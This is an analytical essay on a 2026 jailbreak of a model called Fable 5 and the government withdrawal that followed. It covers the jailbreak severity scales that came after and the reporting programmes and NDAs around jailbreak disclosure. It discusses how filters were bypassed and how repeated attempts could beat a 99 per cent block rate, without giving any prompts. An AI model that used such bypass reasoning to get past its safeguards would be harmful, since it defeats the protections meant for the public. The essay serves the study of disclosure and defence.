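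It is reasonable to fear that a foreign intelligence service with a working jailbreak of Fable 5 might have gained most of what Anthropic reserved for vetted users of Mythos 5. Anthropic had encouraged this fear by advertising Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Withdrawing a hosted model is also an effective precaution, because nobody outside the company has a copy.

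The reasoning fits Mythos 5 less well. Its users already had the model with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's filters gave them little new. Perhaps officials worried about Glasswing's international partners, or wanted to stop all foreign access until they understood the problem.

The administration and Anthropic already distrusted each other. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic was suing over it. In a post of 15 June, Willison (2026) quoted Axios on the administration's conditions for letting the model return. One source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude might be enough, so that officials no longer felt "dismissed", a condition for which a developer can't plan a technical response.

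### Anthropic's comparison with weaker models

Anthropic argued from the first evening that the jailbreak was trivial. It said the flaws the jailbreak had uncovered were few, minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. On 30 June the company published a fuller comparison in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which reported that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model.

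The later account includes a detail missing from the first, that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, and it named eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

If the comparison is accurate, it is strong evidence that those particular outputs gave attackers nothing new, since anyone could have obtained them from Kimi K2.7, an open-source model according to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*. SoylentNews also mentions independent researchers who had found that cheaper open models could replicate much of Mythos's ability to find flaws.

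But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained. A technique that gets Fable 5 to find easy flaws in one program might also get it to find difficult ones in another, where weaker models would fail. To rule this out, someone would have to try the technique on harder targets and compare the results. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but in its post it doesn't describe such a test, how it prompted the other models, or how many attempts they needed.

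Anthropic explained that it had deliberately set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. Amazon's technique got requests within that margin past the filters. Anthropic considered this a minor failure because separate requests for dangerous work, such as building a chain of exploits, would still meet a filter. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that the safeguard had failed at something it was built to do, so "jailbreak" is a fair description even if the answers were harmless. Techzine noticed that Anthropic increasingly preferred the softer word "bypass".

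Anthropic also objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to every company. The UK AI Security Institute's tests support this, since its staff eventually broke every system they tried. The government could reply that it would apply this standard only to models with exceptional cyber abilities, but it had not published such a rule, and Anthropic asked for one. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process defined in law.

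### Nobody independent to settle it

Each party that had examined the jailbreak had a stake in the outcome. Anthropic was losing business while its best public model was offline. The Commerce Department had to justify an order affecting a model that, by Anthropic's count, was deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Amazon's position was the most complicated. It had committed $13 billion to Anthropic and pledged up to $20 billion more if the company met commercial targets, according to IBTimes UK. Anthropic had promised to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. Amazon also competes with Anthropic, so it had something to gain from its rival's embarrassment, but it probably had more to lose from the withdrawal of a product it partly owned and hosted. Its financial interests are therefore not a simple reason to doubt the report.

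The closest thing to a neutral assessment came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, so its praise for the old safeguards is more believable because it would be awkward for the department. But the verdict comes from Anthropic's summary and concerns the safeguards as a whole, so it doesn't settle how serious Amazon's jailbreak was.

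Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was "minor" at most, but conceded that it knew very little about the specifics. Other outsiders also lacked the details, because Anthropic summarised Amazon's report but did not publish it. Publishing the whole report before the fix would have been irresponsible if the government was right about the danger. CERT/CC could instead have reproduced the jailbreak privately and published a short finding on its severity.

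### The new filter and the return of Fable 5

Anthropic worked with the government to train another classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure.

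Lutnick rescinded the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added the safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. He wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The same week, Anthropic proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and opened a programme for reporting them.

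Anthropic claims that the new filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. This is the company's own figure, and the company does not give the number of attempts or the range of wordings it tried. It says that in the remaining cases the model might provide some information, but too little to help an attacker.

A user can also try more than once. If exactly 1 per cent of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, 100 attempts would give about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, and Anthropic's monitoring might well catch a user who kept triggering the filter. The 1 per cent figure also applies only to "the specific technique" in the report, not to reworded versions.

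The filter may not keep much from an attacker in this case. Fable 5 now passes a blocked request to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Opus 4.8 might refuse, but if it answers, the user gets much the same result. This is harmless on Anthropic's view of the risk, while on the government's original view the filter is useful mainly because it stops attackers from using the stronger model on harder targets.

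Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine programming and debugging, but did not say how much more often. A programmer who uses Fable 5 to repair a website may get answers from the older model because of a jailbreak that Anthropic considers insignificant.

Anthropic also promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to let officials test the safeguards it builds in response. In earlier cases, the finder, the developer and sometimes a coordinator had decided when to act. After June, anyone reporting a serious jailbreak to Anthropic had to expect the government to hear of it before the public did.

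### Pliny withholds a jailbreak

In June Pliny posted his claim against Fable 5 within two days of the launch. On 24 July he announced that he had a universal jailbreak but was withholding it, partly to avoid further model bans.

His reason is understandable, because people who jailbreak models also use them, and in June everyone lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak that led to the suspension was narrow. A government that reacted so strongly to it might react at least as strongly to a working universal jailbreak. Techzine reported that OpenAI, apparently also alarmed by the Fable case, was delaying the public release of its GPT-5.6 models and introducing them in stages.

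Not publishing a jailbreak is a rather weak protection against a ban, though. The June order followed private conversations between a chief executive and senior officials, and as far as is known, Pliny's posts on X did not cause it. Another researcher could find the same technique and report it to officials in Washington. Reporting it privately to the developer would reduce that risk more than keeping it secret, because the developer could block the technique first.

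Outsiders also can't test the jailbreak in the announcement because its technique is private. Pliny did publish examples for his June claim, and Anthropic still disputed it. He may have withheld the new technique responsibly, or he may have overstated a narrower one, and readers can't tell which from the announcement alone. Anthropic had written on 30 June that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. If Pliny's technique works on that model, this statement was out of date within a month, but he would have to give the technique to Anthropic or an independent tester to show that.

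## July to December 2026: severity scores and reporting channels

In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one jailbreak of Fable 5 was, and they had no common scale to settle it. On 30 June Anthropic announced that it was developing a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), the partners wanted to measure a jailbreak's impact as well as whether it was possible.

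0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* had already presented a system that gives jailbreak methods a score based on their severity, flexibility and real-world impact, but the companies that make the leading models hadn't agreed to use it.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft severity scale was public by 3 July, when Mitchell (2026) reported on it in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. The scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Its levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each one to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic said the scale was meant to let developers and governments discuss a jailbreak in the same terms.

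An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to find the level. The first axis, capability gain, measures how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up an expert's work. The score is lower if much of the output is wrong and it takes an expert to pick out the useful parts. A score of zero ends the assessment at CJS-0.

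Breadth of capability gain measures how many different targets or tasks a technique works on. Ease of weaponization measures how much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. Anthropic counts only skill with language models here, because capability gain already accounts for knowledge of hacking. The last axis, discoverability, measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the top score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder has kept confidential, gets 0.

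The total sets a minimum level, which the assessor can raise but not lower. The assessor could raise it because a single output is very dangerous, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, or because no fix is likely soon. Mark Russinovich of Microsoft said in 2024 that developers couldn't fix the weakness behind Crescendo in existing models, so a jailbreak of that type might well qualify for the second reason.

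Adjustments can only raise the score, so a developer can't calculate a high score and then lower it. The developer could still give the four axes low scores initially.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In early November 2026 it released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, also for cyber jailbreaks. It set a 21 December deadline for comments and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

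The FMF uses the same four factors as Anthropic under slightly different names, and scores each from 0 to 3.

| FMF's factor | Anthropic's name | What scores 0 | What scores 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | Roughly what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Breadth of capability gain | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack work, with no redesign |
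| Ease of deployment | Ease of weaponization | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can automate the task with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Discoverability | The search needs a lot of money, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look the technique up |

Tom's Hardware calls the two documents "strikingly similar" but has no confirmation that one came from the other. The FMF's version is most likely a revision of Anthropic's. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all worked on the July draft and helped found the FMF, which also includes OpenAI, and both systems measure a jailbreak against the tools available at the time.

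The FMF did change the scoring. It sorts the factors into severity and likelihood, then adds the two category scores for a final rating between low and critical. It also treats capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest, so a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new can't earn a high rating by being easy to use. A zero means that the developer should handle the jailbreak under its ordinary policies and the usual cybersecurity ratings, and the FMF stresses that such a jailbreak can still be harmful.

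### Scoring an invented jailbreak

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets a hosted model to do two unrelated kinds of attack work. The jailbreak scores 3 for scope. The results are clearly better than existing tools can produce but worse than the model could produce without safeguards, so capability gain might be 2. A skilled user has to guide the model through most of each attack, which suggests a 1 for ease of deployment. The researcher spent a lot of money on the search and has told only the developer, so ease of discovery is 0.

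If each category score is the sum of its two factors, severity is 5 out of 6 and likelihood is 1 out of 6, for a total of 6 out of 12. Tom's Hardware doesn't give the cutoffs between ratings, but this total is presumably in the middle.

If the researcher then posts the technique online, ease of discovery rises to 3 and the total to 9, even though the model hasn't changed. If the post includes finished prompts, ease of deployment probably rises too.

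Publication therefore raises a jailbreak's score under both systems, which is reasonable because more attackers can then use it. But this also gives a developer a convenient reason not to hurry while the jailbreak is secret and its score is low, and a reason to refuse when the finder wants to publish, because the score is expected to rise. A low score for discovery also assumes that nobody else has found the technique, which neither the finder nor the developer can know. A score should at least carry a date, and the finder and developer should recalculate it before any details come out.

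The score can also fall over time, even if the jailbreak doesn't change. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find this flaw before anyone knew about it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would now score zero for capability gain because every security scanner detects the flaw.

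With this moving baseline, one company's weak safeguards can lower the score of a jailbreak that works on a competitor's well-protected model. In Tom's Hardware's example, getting a model to flood a website with traffic isn't much of a gain if an attacker could use another model with fewer safeguards. Safeguards differ greatly between models. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried to jailbreak four leading models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The testers failed to break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but they broke both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. It isn't clear whether a model that someone must first pay to jailbreak should count as an existing tool, and the answer could change many scores.

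Even a common scale might not have settled the argument in June. If, as Anthropic said, weaker models could do everything that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do, the jailbreak would have scored zero. But the government would have had to accept that comparison before it could accept the score.

### Ratings without deadlines

Neither system sets a date by which a developer must fix a jailbreak or on which a finder may publish it, whatever its severity rating. Anthropic's draft includes no such date. Kumari's *Explained* describes the FMF's framework as a way to rank risks and decide what to fix first, and mentions no deadline.

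Someone else could attach deadlines to the scores later, as the US government did for software. For years federal agencies relied mainly on CVSS scores to decide how quickly to patch, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. CISA has since replaced that approach with one based on the circumstances of each flaw. Critics had complained that CVSS scores didn't reflect whether attackers were using a flaw or could reach the affected system. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing which flaws to patch by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random.

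The jailbreak scales should do a little better, because half of their factors concern how likely an attack is, but they have no factor for whether criminals are already using the technique. They also rate the technique rather than the product it works on, although Microsoft argued in 2024 that a technique has no severity of its own. A bank, for example, would have to adjust the published score for its own systems, and Resilient Cyber expects most organisations won't bother.

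Resilient Cyber also objects to AI companies owning a scale that measures their own failures, and would prefer that a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, own it. Its author has an interest as a founding member of AIVSS, OWASP's competing system for rating AI flaws. But the objection is fair, and the FMF's version only partly addresses it, because the 
group of developers that now owns the scale is made up of the companies whose models it will rate.

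Jailbreaks that produce instructions for biological or chemical weapons fall outside both frameworks. For those, each company uses its own criteria.

### What the companies accept

Anthropic has the most detailed public terms, and they differ a lot by subject. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past the company's filters and produces detailed information about biological threats. Researchers must apply, and those accepted get free access to the latest model and a set of harmful questions to test it with. They must also sign an NDA. They can say they belong to the programme, but they need Anthropic's consent to reveal a jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it.

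In the summer of 2026 Anthropic opened a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, with much looser rules. The programme doesn't pay, but according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, report it to other companies, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic.

In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic welcomes reports of other jailbreaks by email and asks for enough detail to reproduce them. The rest of the policy covers technical flaws in Anthropic's systems and expressly excludes adversarial testing of its models.

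The table combines Anthropic's own terms with what Barton-Cooper and Gleave found at the other companies by August 2026. The details for Microsoft date from 2024, when Cattell and colleagues described them, and the company may have changed them since.

| Company and channel | Harms covered | Payment | NDA | Right to publish | Right to tell other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, bounty by application | Biological threats, universal jailbreaks only | Up to $35,000 | Yes | Only with consent, even after a fix | Only with consent |
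| Anthropic, open cyber programme | Cyberattacks, Fable 5 only | None | No | Yes, once both sides agree the timing | Yes |
| Anthropic, safety email | Any jailbreak | None mentioned | None mentioned | No rule for jailbreaks | No rule for jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, bounty by application | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Only with consent | Unclear |
| Google, feedback buttons and a legal form | Unsafe or unlawful answers | None mentioned | None mentioned | No rule mentioned | No rule mentioned |
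| xAI (now SpaceXAI), safety email | Problems with the model | None mentioned | None mentioned | No rule mentioned | No rule mentioned |
| Meta, no jailbreak channel | None | None | None | No rule mentioned | No rule mentioned |
| Microsoft in 2024, bug bounty | Prompt injections that reach another user's privileged information | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The companies that pay for jailbreaks involving biological weapons also require the most confidentiality from the people who find them. Finders have more freedom to publish jailbreaks of Google, xAI or Meta models, but only because those companies have set no rules, and they may have nobody to answer a report.

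Anthropic's bounty terms include a rather lopsided clause that lets the company store, share or publish whatever participants send it, for its safety research and related purposes. If a participant's jailbreak also works on ChatGPT, Anthropic can pass it on to OpenAI, but the participant apparently has to ask before doing so.

### The complaint about NDAs and self-grading

Rich Barton-Cooper, who finds jailbreaks, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, published an essay on jailbreak reporting in August 2026. They complain that many companies have no official way to report a jailbreak, that companies with an official channel require permanent silence, and that developers themselves grade the reports by criteria nobody else can see.

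In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a report describing a universal jailbreak, with redacted screenshots. He used the email address that the company's bug bounty terms gave for problems with its models, and got only an automated reply. Someone at xAI may have read the report and blocked the jailbreak without telling him, but he had no way to find out.

He and Gleave also tried Google's feedback tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form to report unlawful content. Neither has room to explain how a jailbreak works, which Google would need to know to stop it. Google also warns on the form that it may not act.

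The two NDAs have no time limit, unlike an ordinary embargo. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks in the essay why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". When OpenAI opened a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, many commenters on the forum Hacker News objected to the NDA, and one with relevant expertise wrote that it was a lot to ask. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that capable testers may already be staying away, though forum comments can't show how many.

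Anthropic's own terms partly support their point about grading, since it pays according to an internal rubric and at its sole discretion. Developers like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to rate jailbreaks as less severe. Gleave's organisation has contacts at most of the large companies, and he reports that they listen but dispute the severity of its findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards. The essay gives no examples of a jailbreak that a developer underrated, though an NDA would make such examples hard to publish.

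Both men would probably benefit from better reporting channels, and an organisation like FAR.AI might be hired to grade reports. But FAR.AI tests models for OpenAI, so Gleave was criticising a company his organisation works for.

### The case for secrecy

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the main reason for an NDA, which is that publishing a jailbreak before the developer has blocked it gives attackers a working tool. With biological weapons, one success could do great harm. Anthropic also gives participants a list of dangerous questions and may tell them details of its filters, both of which would help an attacker.

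These reasons are weaker once the developer has fixed the problem. A company could reply that a reworded version may still work, which is a decent argument for keeping the exact prompts private for longer. It could also reply that the same technique may still work on another company's model, which is an argument for telling that company, though the NDAs make this difficult. Neither is a reason to stop a researcher from saying, a year later, that they once found a universal jailbreak and that the developer took four months to block it.

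Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks because of pressure after the government's order in June, not because those jailbreaks are less dangerous. The timing supports this view, but security researchers have a long tradition of publishing software flaws, and defenders can use much of what they publish. Instructions for making a pathogen have far fewer defensive uses, so some difference between the programmes would make sense even without government pressure.

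Google gives a different reason for not running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks. It argues that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which a system built around individual bug reports would handle badly. Complete protection seems to be out of reach. Resilient Cyber points to a proof published in June 2026, in which Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, concludes that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. But a developer can often block a single technique quickly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention methods that need only a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks, and Anthropic trained a new filter against Amazon's technique in under three weeks. Google's argument is therefore a weak reason to leave people without a way to describe what they found, though it is a good reason not to promise a permanent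 fix.

The volume of reports is probably a more practical obstacle. At DEF CON in 2024, a panel struggled with 200 reports in two days, and a popular chatbot could attract far more, most of them trivial. A published severity scale would help because a company could announce that it accepts only reports above a certain level.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that lawyers are part of the reason companies leave reports unanswered. If a company acknowledges a report and someone later uses the jailbreak to hurt people, the acknowledgement could help the victims prove negligence. Legal scholars had warned in 2024 that fear of liability might deter developers from documenting risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm, as evidence that companies worry about being held liable. OpenAI backed away from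 the bill after public criticism, and Anthropic had opposed it from the start. The testimony shows that OpenAI cared about liability in general, but it is thin evidence about why any company leaves an email unanswered, because an overworked safety team would also fail to reply.

Too much secrecy has its own risks. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid reporting channels, a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market. Its own cyber programme is unpaid, which is a little inconsistent with that warning. Other finders post their jailbreaks on X.

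### A clearing house for jailbreaks

For the short term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers' NDAs let finders report a weakness to governments and to other companies whose models share it. Developers would accept reports on every serious kind of harm, and would do so all year instead of in windows of a month or two. They would also publish their grading criteria in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them. A finder who disagreed with a grade could ideally appeal to an independent expert. If the company overruled the expert, a senior manager would have to sign the decision, and it would count in published statistics.

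In the longer term they want an independent clearing house. A researcher would send it one report after passing an identity check. Its staff would grade the jailbreak on a standard scale, and outside specialists would judge whether the model's answers were dangerous. The clearing house would then tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. After the embargo, it would help the finder publish, pay a reward from a fund financed by the developers, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

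This goes further than the coordination centre that Longpre and others proposed in 2025, because the clearing house would also grade reports and pay for them. It would tell everyone about a jailbreak on the same day, whereas in 2025 CERT/CC told X about two jailbreaks a month after it told OpenAI. Someone like David Kuszmar, who spent weeks looking for a contact at OpenAI, would need to find only one address.

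The funding is a weak point, because developers who pay for the rewards could threaten to leave if the published figures embarrassed them, and the essay doesn't explain how the clearing house would resist that. The plan to tell governments immediately also looks riskier after June, when a report about one jailbreak ended with a model offline for more than two weeks. A finder who only wanted a bug fixed might hesitate to risk that. A common severity scale would help only if officials used it too. Axios reported in July that US agencies had until 1 August to set up their own classified process for testing frontier models.

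### FLARE-AI and sharing between developers

A small version of the clearing house already exists. FLARE-AI, an open-source tool released in July 2026 by researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities, sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's coordination process. A finder fills in a report once, and CERT/CC can pass it to the companies concerned. CERT/CC has handled software flaws since 1988 and had already published notes on jailbreaks, so the tool builds on an organisation that developers know. But its makers haven't announced any payment for finders, and no company has to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the tool early-stage and hope that pressure from regulators will persuade developers to take part.

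Developers can also warn each other directly. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This looks like a more formal version of the scheme Anthropic proposed in 2023. In principle, it could fix much of the damage from the NDAs. If a researcher reports a jailbreak only to Anthropic and can't contact OpenAI, OpenAI could still learn of it through the Forum.

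Outsiders can't tell whether this happens. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to publish how much they use the agreement. They would also like members to share data for training filters, much as makers of self-driving cars share crash data. Competing companies have some reason to hold back, since a rival's weak safeguards make their own look better. They also have a reason to cooperate, because a serious attack with any company's model could bring restrictions on all of them. The agreement binds only members, so anyone who finds a jailbreak that also works on a non-member's model would still have to contact that company separately.

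### What the law requires

The main legal reporting duties so far concern incidents, and a jailbreak report usually isn't one. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Both laws define these incidents largely by harm that has already happened, such as deaths or injuries, so a report of a jailbreak that nobody has yet misused probably wouldn't trigger either duty, however dangerous the technique.

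The Californian law also protects whistleblowers, but only employees of the developers. Outsiders who break a company's usage policy to test its model aren't covered, and still depend mostly on the company's promise not to sue. Anthropic makes such a promise to people who follow its disclosure policy. But the policy excludes adversarial testing of models, so it isn't clear that the promise covers the jailbreak reports that Anthropic invites people to email.
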